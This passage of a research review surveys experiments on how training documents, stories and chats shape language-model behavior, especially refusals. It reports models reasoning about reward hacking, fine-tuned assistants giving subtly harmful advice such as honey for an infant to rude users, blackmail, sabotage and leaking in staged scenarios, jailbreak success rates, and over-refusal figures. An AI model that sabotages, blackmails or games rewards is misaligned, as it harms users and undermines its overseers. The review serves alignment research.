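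Berglund and colleagues had earlier found a more extreme version of this effect. They trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning to write film reviews as the chatbot Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for positive reviews and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and never mentioned German. Models that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to write in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models without that training never learned to. By the end, the models that had learned to write in German tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

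Hu and colleagues also found a difference between their models that testing right after supervised fine-tuning would have missed. At that point, none of the models reasoned about reward often. But when the researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating, the models that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude began to reason about reward much more than the others.

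These results support putting documents before demonstrations, since a description can make a later behavior easier to learn even if it has no visible effect at first. They also suggest that a model trained on documents about a careful and honest AI, and then on refusals, might identify with that AI and adopt its other qualities. Imran and colleagues couldn't test this because each of their chatbots had only one habit.

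### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest how such generalization might work. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including one in which it always had to choose the safer of two options. To see what fine-tuning had changed, they trained only a small set of added weights in a single layer and measured what those weights contributed.

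Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in almost the same direction whatever the text, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, it had added one fixed vector. For the model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "clarinet" and terms for reduction in several languages. Training only a fixed vector produced much the same generalization.

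The researchers suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution, and that fine-tuning just strengthens those representations. But all their tasks used examples, so this isn't direct evidence about descriptions. If descriptions work the same way, they should be most effective for behavior the model already has a concept of, such as speaking German. Berglund and colleagues similarly note that GPT-3 already knew how to do the tasks in their experiments, and that new tasks would be a harder test.

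Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed vector could make a model take risks only when a trigger was present. The effect of a fixed vector can therefore depend on the prompt, so a fixed push toward refusal would not necessarily cause over-refusal.

### Descriptions in the prompt

A model can make poor use of a description even when the description is in its prompt and doesn't have to be recalled. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured a description's value as the number of demonstrations it could replace. Their test asked language models to predict a number from a few samples and a statement about where the number was likely to be. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the value that an ideal statistical predictor would get from a very precise statement. With reasoning, four of the six predicted nearly as well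 as the ideal predictor.

Models can have trouble applying a description even when memory isn't the problem. Reasoning also helped with descriptions learned in training. Cook and colleagues' models were more accurate when they could work through a function step by step than when they had to answer at once. Berglund and colleagues' models had to act on the descriptions without written reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how much less a description is worth when it might not apply. In one example, a precise description was worth about 106 demonstrations if it was certain to apply, but fewer than 5 if there was a 10% chance that it concerned the wrong task. Demonstrations could restore much of its value by showing whether it applied, but only in large numbers. After 100 demonstrations, the description was worth about 84 more. The calculation covers only descriptions in prompts,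 but a similar problem may arise in pretraining text, which contains many contradictory claims about what AI systems do.

### Conditions for acting on a description

The best-supported condition for a model to adopt a described behavior is that the text states the behavior in varied ways. Berglund and colleagues found no effect from identical copies, and Cook and colleagues had to vary the text that introduced each function. The successful document sets, including those Tice and colleagues used in pretraining, also vary widely in wording and genre.

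Larger or more capable models are also usually more likely to adopt a described behavior. GPT-4o recognized itself as Pangolin and GPT-4o mini didn't, and the documents in Baines and colleagues' experiments had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters. But Meinke and Evans found small effects in a model with only 0.4 billion parameters, so there is no fixed minimum size.

The model also has to connect the description to itself. The clearest successes came when the prompt gave the chatbot's name, and accuracy fell when the model had to work out the name from another document. Documents about an assistant with the same name as the deployed model should therefore work better than documents about AI systems in general, at least when the name appears in the prompt.

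Findings differ more on whether a model first needs to see examples of other descriptions that turned out to be true. Such examples were essential for executing code, helped with the invented chatbots, and didn't help with medical refusals. A model may need fewer of them for simple or familiar behavior than for a new procedure.

Finally, demonstrations shouldn't contradict the description. In the medical experiment, 24 demonstrations outweighed statements in 200 phrasings. Because training always included those demonstrations, we can't tell from the experiment how often a model would refuse after descriptions alone. Repeating it with a current model, with and without the demonstrations, would be an easy way to find out.

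## Which characters in a text the assistant takes after

When researchers tested whether a model would act like Pangolin or PRISM-4, they usually put that chatbot's name in the prompt. But in ordinary text, such as a story, a refusal belongs to a particular character, often a person, and nothing links that character to the assistant that will later answer users.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which characters influence the assistant. Its main experiments used stories about people, with no AI characters. The researchers measured harmful advice, task preferences and odd speech habits, but not refusal of harmful requests. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a finished chat model, either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6.

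### Helpers who turn on rude people

Each story was 500 to 1,000 words long and showed one person asking another for help. A language model wrote the dialogue first and added narration in a second pass. The researchers then turned the story into a chat in which a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with it. The user's request never mentioned the behavior under study, and the researchers computed the loss only on the reply.

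In the first experiment, the helper gives good advice on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip, until the other person insults them. The helper then stays calm and friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained this sabotage. In the rest, both people stayed polite and the advice stayed good.

Another model then played a user in five-turn conversations with each fine-tuned model. The conversations covered 12 situations that weren't in the stories, some of them much riskier, such as adjusting a dose of insulin. In half of them, the user insulted the assistant once. One assistant first gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the insult.

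| Stories used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 benign | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 benign, 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

The sabotage stories in the last row made up only 1.7% of the data. With 2,000 of these stories, the rate was even higher. That model gave confident, severely harmful advice in 27.5% of conversations with rude users, compared with 9.1% for the model trained on 100. The assistant generally still identified itself as an AI.

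A model that abandons good advice after an insult may just be giving in to an unhappy user. To check this, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the user gave an insult unrelated to the advice, then neutrally presented a safe and an unsafe option. One user mentions an eight-month-old son, then asks whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal (honey can cause botulism in infants). After an insult, the model trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. The model trained on 100 stories almost never did. The evidence of real sabotage by GPT-4.1 is therefore strong after training on 2,000 stories, but the 16% figure may partly reflect a tendency to give in.

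Kimi-K2.6 was more susceptible. After training on 100 sabotage stories, it recommended the unsafe option to rude users between 3.2% and 21.5% of the time. But the version trained only on benign stories also did so 12.6% of the time in one scenario, so the effect of the sabotage stories is less clear.

### Preferences that nobody states

In the second experiment, only the narration suggested what the helpers liked, not anything they said. Some helpers worked on spreadsheets and others comforted people through a job loss or a death, and all of them gave competent advice. One helper starts typing at once when a friend asks about merging two spreadsheets, while another stops in the middle of a keystroke. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narrator stated a preference outright.

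They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each version and asked it which of two tasks it would prefer. They also asked it to choose between solving logic puzzles and recommending comforting films or books, a related pair of tasks that didn't appear in the stories.

| Narration | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36% | 38% |
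| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The assistant learned to avoid spreadsheet tasks without being shown a helper turning one down. The effect on related tasks was clear in only one direction, since 32% is close to the neutral figure. Neutral stories also moved GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets, so comparing the two opposite versions with each other gives better evidence than comparing either one with the original model.

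Narration could matter in the same way for refusals, although nobody has tested this. Two stories might contain the same courteous refusal to forge a prescription, but one narrator describes the assistant's worry about the patient and the other describes its disgust at being asked. If attitudes transfer as these preferences did, the second story could make a model less willing to discuss medication at all. Anthropic's stories about AIs with good "mental health" rely on the same effect to encourage healthier attitudes.

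### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

To find out which characters most influence the assistant, the researchers put two kinds of helper into the same dataset and gave each a meaningless habit. When someone says "don't do X", the helpful and polite characters start talking about bees, and their rivals start talking about crows. If the fine-tuned assistant brings up bees after a user forbids something, it probably got the habit from the helpful characters. The researchers also trained models with the two animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

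Each dataset had 4,000 stories about each kind of character, and half of the stories left out the trigger. The rivals were dismissive, sarcastic, or secretly harmful helpers, or polite people in another role, such as a peer or the person asking for help. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful character's habit more often than the rival's in all five comparisons. When the rival was dismissive, it adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in 10%. When the rival was a polite help-seeker, the difference was much smaller, about 30% to 20%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant takes more from characters that resemble it. They also found it in GPT-4.1, and with characters who respond to rudeness by talking like pirates or Shakespeare.

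A dismissive character's stories differ from a polite one's in tone and many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of disposition. In a more tightly controlled experiment, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name on a mug or sweatshirt, then filled it with either an elite name such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%.

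Opinions transferred too. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first and the others for helping people alive today, the fine-tuned model favored the future in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 21.1% when the universities were swapped and 27.5% when they were assigned at random. The researchers doubt that prestige simply makes a speaker more believable, because Slocum and colleagues had found that a source's credibility made little difference to which facts a model absorbed. However, that study did not include competing claims. Either way, a character's influence can depend on traits that no developer deliberately gave the assistant.

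The fine-tuned models still had the losing habits. When a system prompt told them to be dismissive or sarcastic, the matching character's habit became the more common one. Prompts for a saboteur or a peer had weaker effects and mostly suppressed the helpful character's habit. In a further test, the rival was just as helpful but sarcastic, wrote in numbered lists and closed every reply in French. When the researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, the rival's habit dominated once two were present, and the ordinary helper's habit almost vanished with all three. Training had therefore attached each habit to a type of character, and the assistant showed it only to the extent that it was playing that type.

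### The same stories as plain documents

Because the assistant wrote each story in a chat reply, training raised the probability of the helper's words within the assistant's own turn. Pretraining doesn't do this. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as ordinary documents, without the chat format.

A base model has no settled assistant persona, so the experiment used sample dialogues to prompt it to play either a helpful and honest AI assistant or Fred, who answers grudgingly and would rather be watching television. The AI assistant took more from the helpful character in all five comparisons. Fred took more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters than from the helpful one, but more from the helpful one than from the peer or the help-seeker. The affinity effect therefore doesn't depend on chat formatting or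 an existing assistant persona.

Three details limit what this implies for pretraining. Transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data. The habits also appeared less than 10% of the time, on average, when the trigger was in the user's first message, where many harmful requests appear. The base model had no post-training after the stories, so the test can't show whether the effect would last.

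Minder and colleagues followed a character from pretraining through post-training. They placed a special marker before each of their first-person reflections and later used the same marker to open the assistant's turn in chats. Before post-training, their 3-billion-parameter model was only 2.8 percentage points less misaligned than the ordinary model on dilemmas about AI risk. After post-training on replies written to express the same persona, the difference was 18.2 points. The benefit on these dilemmas didn't appear when post-training used ordinary replies from the source datasets. It depended on whether the assistant in the chats sounded like the character from pretraining and shared its values, while sharing the marker made little difference.

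They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of their constitution. The model still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without the reflections never cited them. Some of the character from pretraining had carried over to the assistant without being demonstrated in a chat.

### "Claude" and "you"

A shared name helps the assistant take after a character, but it isn't enough. In Kutasov and colleagues' research-sabotage test, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called "Claude" than when it had a random name, but it still misbehaved fairly often.

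The other concerns models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The researchers asked these models open-ended questions about values, and the answers differed depending on whether the question was "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The difference remained when later training included demonstrations of the assistant following the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully identify with the Claude persona.

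Developers writing about refusals therefore have a reason to test both wordings. A model could correctly describe which requests Claude declines and still treat that as information about a different model. However, neither observation measured refusals, and both come from Claude models, whose name appears in a lot of text.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is the most developed account of why the assistant should take after any character. In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

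On this account, training on any input $x$ with reply $y$ should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input. This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the assistant worse in general. If the prompt asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the wider misbehavior doesn't develop.

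By the same logic, a demonstrated refusal teaches a model more than when to refuse. In an example from Marks and colleagues, an assistant with confidential instructions could deny knowing of any or say that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and training on it should produce an assistant that is more willing to lie. Similarly, "I can't help with forging a prescription" should be a better demonstration than "I don't know what a prescription looks like".

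Studies of models' internal activity fit the first part of the account. Anthropic compared this activity as models played many roles, and found that the largest source of variation was how much a role resembled the assistant. Consultants, analysts and evaluators were at the assistant-like end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans were at the other. Marks and colleagues add that the same dimension exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for particular traits from early pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the same traits in the post-trained model. Representations of character traits therefore form early, though this doesn't show that any particular story determines which character the assistant becomes.

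The bees and crows are harder to explain. Let $c_1$ be an assistant that talks about bees when a user forbids something, and $c_2$ one that talks about crows. If training selects between them as Bayesian updating would, then

$$\frac{p(c_1 \mid x, y)}{p(c_2 \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, c_1)}{p(y \mid x, c_2)} \cdot \frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)}$$

Here $x$ is a request for a story and $y$ is the story. Either assistant could write either story, so the first factor on the right should be close to 1. Even if assistants tended to write about their own habits, the evidence would cancel out because the data contained as many crow stories as bee stories. Yet the assistant reliably favored the helpful character's habit.

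*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate the persona selection model because stories about other people are not direct evidence about the assistant. It adds that such arbitrary habits are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining. The paper suggests that the language model instead matches internal states, so that if its state just after the trigger in a chat is similar enough to its state at that point in a story, it produces the same behavior.

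The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In the weighted sum used earlier to explain blackmail, selecting a persona changes each character's weight $p(c \mid x)$, while the stories could change how a character behaves. A model that learns that helpful people talk about bees will predict the same of an assistant it represents as a helpful person. Marks and colleagues already expect stories to work this way when they recommend adding good AI role models to the training data. Surprisingly, the role models may not need to be AIs. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs didn't transfer significantly better than stories about people.

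The assistant's refusals may depend less on characters from pretraining than its politeness does. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training creates some internal features from scratch (under 1% in one study), and that these often relate to behavior such as refusing.

### Choosing who refuses

None of these studies varied who does the refusing in the training text, so their implications for refusal data are inferences. For stories, the affinity effect suggests that a curt refuser will have less influence than a helpful one. An assistant that answers "No" and ends the chat resembles the dismissive helper, whose habit transferred about a fifth as often as the helpful character's. An assistant that declines to forge the prescription but suggests calling the pharmacist should have more influence. Showing the same character answering ordinary questions earlier in the story may help even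 more, because the models were influenced by how a character behaved before the trigger.

Among harmful examples, a kind, knowledgeable adviser who betrays rude clients might do more damage than a cold machine bent on conquest. A blocklist of terms such as "HAL 9000" would miss the adviser's story because it contains no AI. *Story Imprinting* cites one sign that human characters in real pretraining data influence AI assistants in this way. Grosse and colleagues (2023) traced an AI assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down back to the training text, and found that one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

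Maini and colleagues replaced the speaker labels in RefuseWeb with personal names and occupations, so many of its dialogues show someone other than an AI assistant refusing. Under the persona selection model, that makes them weaker evidence about the assistant. But the speakers who refuse are polite, give reasons and offer alternatives. They therefore resemble the assistant in the ways that mattered most in the story experiments, so the evidence may be only slightly weaker.

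The variety of characters could even be useful. A habit learned from one type of character nearly vanished when a prompt asked for another type. If only a courteous assistant demonstrates refusals, they might weaken in the same way when a user tells the model to play someone sarcastic or reckless, which is a common jailbreak.

The character making the request may also have some influence on the assistant. Polite help-seekers passed on their habit about two thirds as often as helpers did, and in a refusal dialogue the help-seeker is asking for malware or a forged document. Pretraining trains the model to write the help-seeker's lines too. To test their effect, a developer could leave the request out of the loss and compare the resulting model with one trained on both speakers. To test how much the refusing speaker's identity matters, the developer could train two more copies on the same dialogues,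 labeling that speaker as an AI assistant in one and using a human name in the other.

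## Whether format, content or stated reasons make the difference

A refusal dialogue and an article about AI behavior usually differ in format, content and how fully they give reasons. If a model trained on one behaves better than a model trained on the other, any of these differences could be the cause. Several teams have tried to vary only one of them. Few fully succeeded, and most measured something other than refusal of harmful requests.

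### The same information as documents and as chats

Kutasov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formats. They used several sets of documents about Claude's constitution. One set stated what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, another reported how Claude tends to behave, and another described what Claude prefers to do. To turn each document into a chat, Claude wrote a question a user might ask, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the assistant's answer. They then trained some models on the documents and others on the chats.

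Models trained on documents were better at recalling what the constitution says and less likely to invent things about it, whichever set they trained on. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

The researchers don't fully understand why documents worked better, but they hypothesize that the gap comes from the model's earlier training. They suggest that a model tends to absorb a new document as knowledge because it gets most of its true information from documents, while from chats it mainly learns how to use information it already has. When a chat shows the assistant stating a fact the model has never seen, training can make that answer more probable in two ways. The model can come to treat the fact as true, or it can learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic. The second would explain the poor hallucination scores.

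If they are right, documents are better mainly at teaching knowledge. This helps with a long policy the model has never read, but less with ordinary refusals, because a model doesn't need new facts to decline to forge a prescription. The scores fit this reading, since the gap was smallest on the test that depended most on behavior. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, so the knowledge may have helped their behavior too. But those models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both scores.

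Kutasov and colleagues present their result as matching an earlier one from Slocum and colleagues, but the earlier evidence is weaker than this suggests. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, mostly using documents. They also generated chats about the same false facts with a similar process and concluded that chats "can also work well".

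Their other experiments suggest that variety may matter more than the choice between documents and chats. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the false fact directly, but it greatly improved the results when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere, such as when estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. A developer who tests a model only by asking about its refusal policy could therefore miss most of the benefit of varied text.

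Slocum and colleagues also had Claude revise a set of poor documents in different ways. Making the documents more consistent and more direct about the false fact helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from documents that imitated blog posts, papers and podcasts, or that discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report. They think this is partly because such documents vary more in format. Both teams' results could therefore reflect variety rather than realism.

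### Documents about animal welfare

*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a much larger advantage for documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The documents resembled institutional reports and associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. In each pair, a user asked a question that invited a callous answer and an AI gave a compassionate one. On a benchmark of 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the model trained on pairs scored 40.4%.

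Format is only one of several possible causes. The documents were much longer than the pairs, and the researchers computed the loss on all of the documents' tokens. For the pairs, they computed it only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The loss therefore covered 5.12 million tokens for the model trained on documents, about 27 times the 0.19 million for the model trained on pairs. The researchers acknowledge that they compared two whole training methods rather than just two formats.

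The short answers may also have lowered the model's score. The benchmark gives credit for citing evidence, weighing trade-offs and considering later effects, and a model that has learned to answer in 74 tokens has little room to do so. This could help explain why its score rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. The document-trained model's score fell to 52.2% over the same training, so the difference between the two almost disappeared.

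Another experiment in the paper kept the document format and changed the content. One set of 5,400 documents praised concern for animal welfare without mentioning AI. The other was similar but said that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The second set made the model noticeably more compassionate toward animals. This result supports the idea that a description works better when the model can connect it to the assistant, although this experiment also tested compassion rather than refusal.

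### Harmful advice rewritten as code

Research on emergent misalignment, the wider misbehavior that can follow narrow training on harmful content or unpopular tastes, provides evidence that format can matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished chat models on the same content in two formats. In one example, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it admits to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". In the other format, the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favorite style of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

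The researchers converted harmful medical advice and unpopular tastes into code, and insecure code into advice. They asked each model a set of open-ended questions and counted the misaligned answers. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Because both versions are dialogues, the experiment can't show whether dialogues work better than documents, but it does show that a model can learn much less from the same content when the format changes.

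The researchers explain this in terms of distance. For a test prompt $x$, let $h(x)$ be the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and let $\bar{h}_D$ be its average activity on the prompts in the training data. The distance is

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar{h}_D\big)$$

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The researchers chose the layer with the best correlation for each model, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger, but they found the same pattern in many other layers.

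For refusals, this favors demonstrations, because a dialogue in which someone requests a forged prescription is probably closer to a real request for one than a news report about AI is. But distance can't be the whole explanation. In the paper, misalignment also fell for the dataset that began as insecure code, even though rewriting it as advice should have brought it closer to the test questions. Perhaps any conversion loses something. If so, the chats in Anthropic's comparison were at a disadvantage, because all of them were converted from documents. Converting some natural chats into documents would show how much of the gap came from the conversion.

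Kutasov and colleagues found another effect of context when they trained a model with reinforcement learning to handle harmful requests. They left the user's messages unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. With these additions, misbehavior in the staged scenarios fell faster during training. The scenarios give the model tools, so practice at declining may carry over better when the training context resembles the later one. But the new system prompts also changed the content, since some tried to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable.

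### Web pages in the assistant's turn

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested whether text written by people can cause emergent misalignment. They first identified internal features that made chat models misbehave when artificially strengthened. One such feature responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation.

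They used these pages to fine-tune three chat models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. In one version, the user says "Tell me about this" and the assistant replies with the raw page. In another, a language model wrote a suitable question for each page, and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. In the third, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer.

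The human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. With the cleaned-up pages, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The raw pages did worse, often producing output that read like a web page. The newly written pairs raised the rate of misaligned answers in the same model to 10.4% (25 of 240), with just under 10% incoherent. Pairs based on one model's pages also raised the rate in another model, to as high as 10.8%.

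All three versions had a user's turn and an assistant's turn, so this result doesn't show that dialogues have more effect than documents. The versions differed in whether the assistant's turn read like an assistant's reply. The newly written pairs may also have expressed the harmful ideas more directly. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the important factor was the structure of the replies or the fact that a language model wrote them. They suggest testing replies written by people, which would separate the two.

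The content still mattered. The 27-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers was 4.0% when GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs inspired by random web pages, compared with 10.4% for the selected pages. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected pages as with random ones.

Training on the raw pages also changed the models internally in ways that didn't appear in their answers. The researchers trained on the pages for one feature at a time, and that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. A model can therefore absorb the ideas in a text without adopting them as the assistant's behavior. The researchers suggest that the newly written pairs attached a character from pretraining to the assistant rather than creating a new one, which is close to the persona selection model. On this account, demonstrations serve to attach a character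 to the assistant, which documents may do poorly.

These results cast further doubt on Anthropic's comparison of documents and chats. The assistant's answers in those chats were lightly rephrased documents, so the chats may have resembled the cleaned-up web pages more than natural conversation. Their weaker results don't show that well-written chats would also do worse than documents.

The choice of writer can affect results with documents too. In the animal-welfare experiments, three language models wrote documents from the same templates. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Each score comes from a single trained model, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, a study that uses one writer for its documents and another for its dialogues could mistake a difference between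 writers for a difference between formats.

### Declining with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues also kept the format and the assistant's decision the same and changed the reasoning. They generated staged scenarios in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model, on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use the unethical option. They then measured its misalignment rate in the similar scenarios they used for their other tests.

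Although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even less well. The researchers think that model's scores were a poor measure of behavior in such situations.

The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the transcripts and removed them before training. The most effective instructions told the assistant to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and argue openly against unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to people. The resulting transcripts contained more discussion of ethics and values, and training on them lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

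The original transcripts did include some reasons. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its analysis on its goals and the rival's safety record, then rejects sabotage because it would compromise the AI's integrity. In a transcript generated with the instructions, an AI faces an unfair performance comparison. It recognizes that changing the data would be falsification and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The second assistant gives more ethical reasons but also has a better plan, so the improvement may have come from both.

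### Advice for people with dilemmas

Training on scenarios so similar to the test might have fixed only the behavior being tested. The researchers therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset in which the user has the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives advice. They made the chats in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
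2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each one.
4. Have Claude revise the prompt.
5. Generate a reply, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the reply to follow that section as closely as possible.

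In one chat, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses. The current rule requires human approval for any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a number. It explains that it doesn't know the grid well enough to decide and that the decision should involve the operations team, executives and possibly regulators. It then suggests allowing immediate automated responses only when they are easy to reverse and unlikely to do much damage.

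The table shows how training on these chats compared with training on the staged scenarios.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Staged scenarios, assistant declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Staged scenarios with more ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
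| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The model trained on advice chats did as well on the test as the one trained on the larger set of staged scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text, even though the chats were much less like the test. It also did better than the models trained on staged scenarios on a broader audit of misaligned behavior.

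The last row shows the result without the rewriting step. These chats had the same format and the same kinds of dilemmas, and the assistant already had instructions to follow the constitution, but training on them lowered the misalignment rate by only 3 points compared with no further training. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from improving the replies.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The ablation fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a rewritten reply could give different advice as well as better reasons. A developer could isolate the effect of the reasons by keeping the final advice word for word and removing only the explanation.

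These results also don't favor documents over dialogues, because all the datasets in the table consist of demonstrations, either conversations or transcripts of an assistant at work. The results show that a model can learn much more from a demonstration in which the assistant reasons well than from one in which it only makes the right choice. The reasoning was part of the visible reply, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning in these datasets.

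Kim and Kim found that explaining the harm without a refusal statement kept models safe and reduced over-refusal, which is the closest evidence about harmful user requests. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that adding reasons to rules in documents also helped in their email-agent tests. Reasons therefore seem to help in both formats, though the Moral Education experiment can't confirm this.

### Resisting harmful requests without practicing refusals

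Lowet and Kurzeja (*Constitutional Adapters*, 2026) tested whether this kind of text can also protect a model from harmful users. They first trained on examples of blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalized poorly to new kinds of attack. They then adapted Anthropic's approach and generated about 2,000 advice chats (5 million tokens) and 16,000 stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution (40 million tokens). None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, and they filtered out advice chats in which the assistant refused.

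They used the text to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter had about 213,000 parameters, compared with more than 4 billion in the model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained it on the base model and then attached it to the finished chat model. The text was plain, without chat template markers, and the loss covered the user's message as well as the assistant's reply. So although the advice was dialogue, its format was closer to that of pretraining text.

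For comparison, the researchers trained a second adapter on chats and stories based on a handbook about careful work. The handbook covered topics such as how to handle mistakes but left out ethics, honesty and harm. Its chats offered ordinary help with activities such as gardening. The process and the amount of text were almost the same for both adapters, so the format was nearly constant. The researchers then subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to cancel out side effects the two shared.

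The table gives averages over three training runs. The attacks in the first column use a single message, and those in the second build up over a long conversation. The last column averages results on two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Adapter | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, long conversation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 41% |
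| Careful-work handbook | 48% | 94% | 34% |
| Constitution | 3% | 83% | 51% |
| Constitution minus handbook | 4% | 67% | 54% |

The handbook text made the model less safe against single-message attacks, while similar text based on the constitution made it much safer. Format can't explain this difference. But the handbook lacks both the constitution's principles and the reasons behind them, so the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible. Long-conversation attacks were much harder to resist, and most succeeded even against the best of these adapters.

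This is stronger evidence about harmful requests than most research on descriptions provides. It also comes from a small model. Documents had no effect on a model of similar size in Baines and colleagues' experiments, although the content and test were different. Results in three other model families were generally similar to those in Qwen, but somewhat smaller and more variable.

The constitution adapter also reduced misbehavior when no user asked for harm. In a staged scenario where the model could leak embarrassing information, the leak rate fell from 39% to under 2%, while the handbook adapter left it about the same. With a different kind of add-on, which adjusts the model's internal activity directly, even the handbook text reduced leaking by about 24 points. But it also lowered scores on a test of tool use by 33 points, so the model may have leaked less because it was less able to use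 its email tool.

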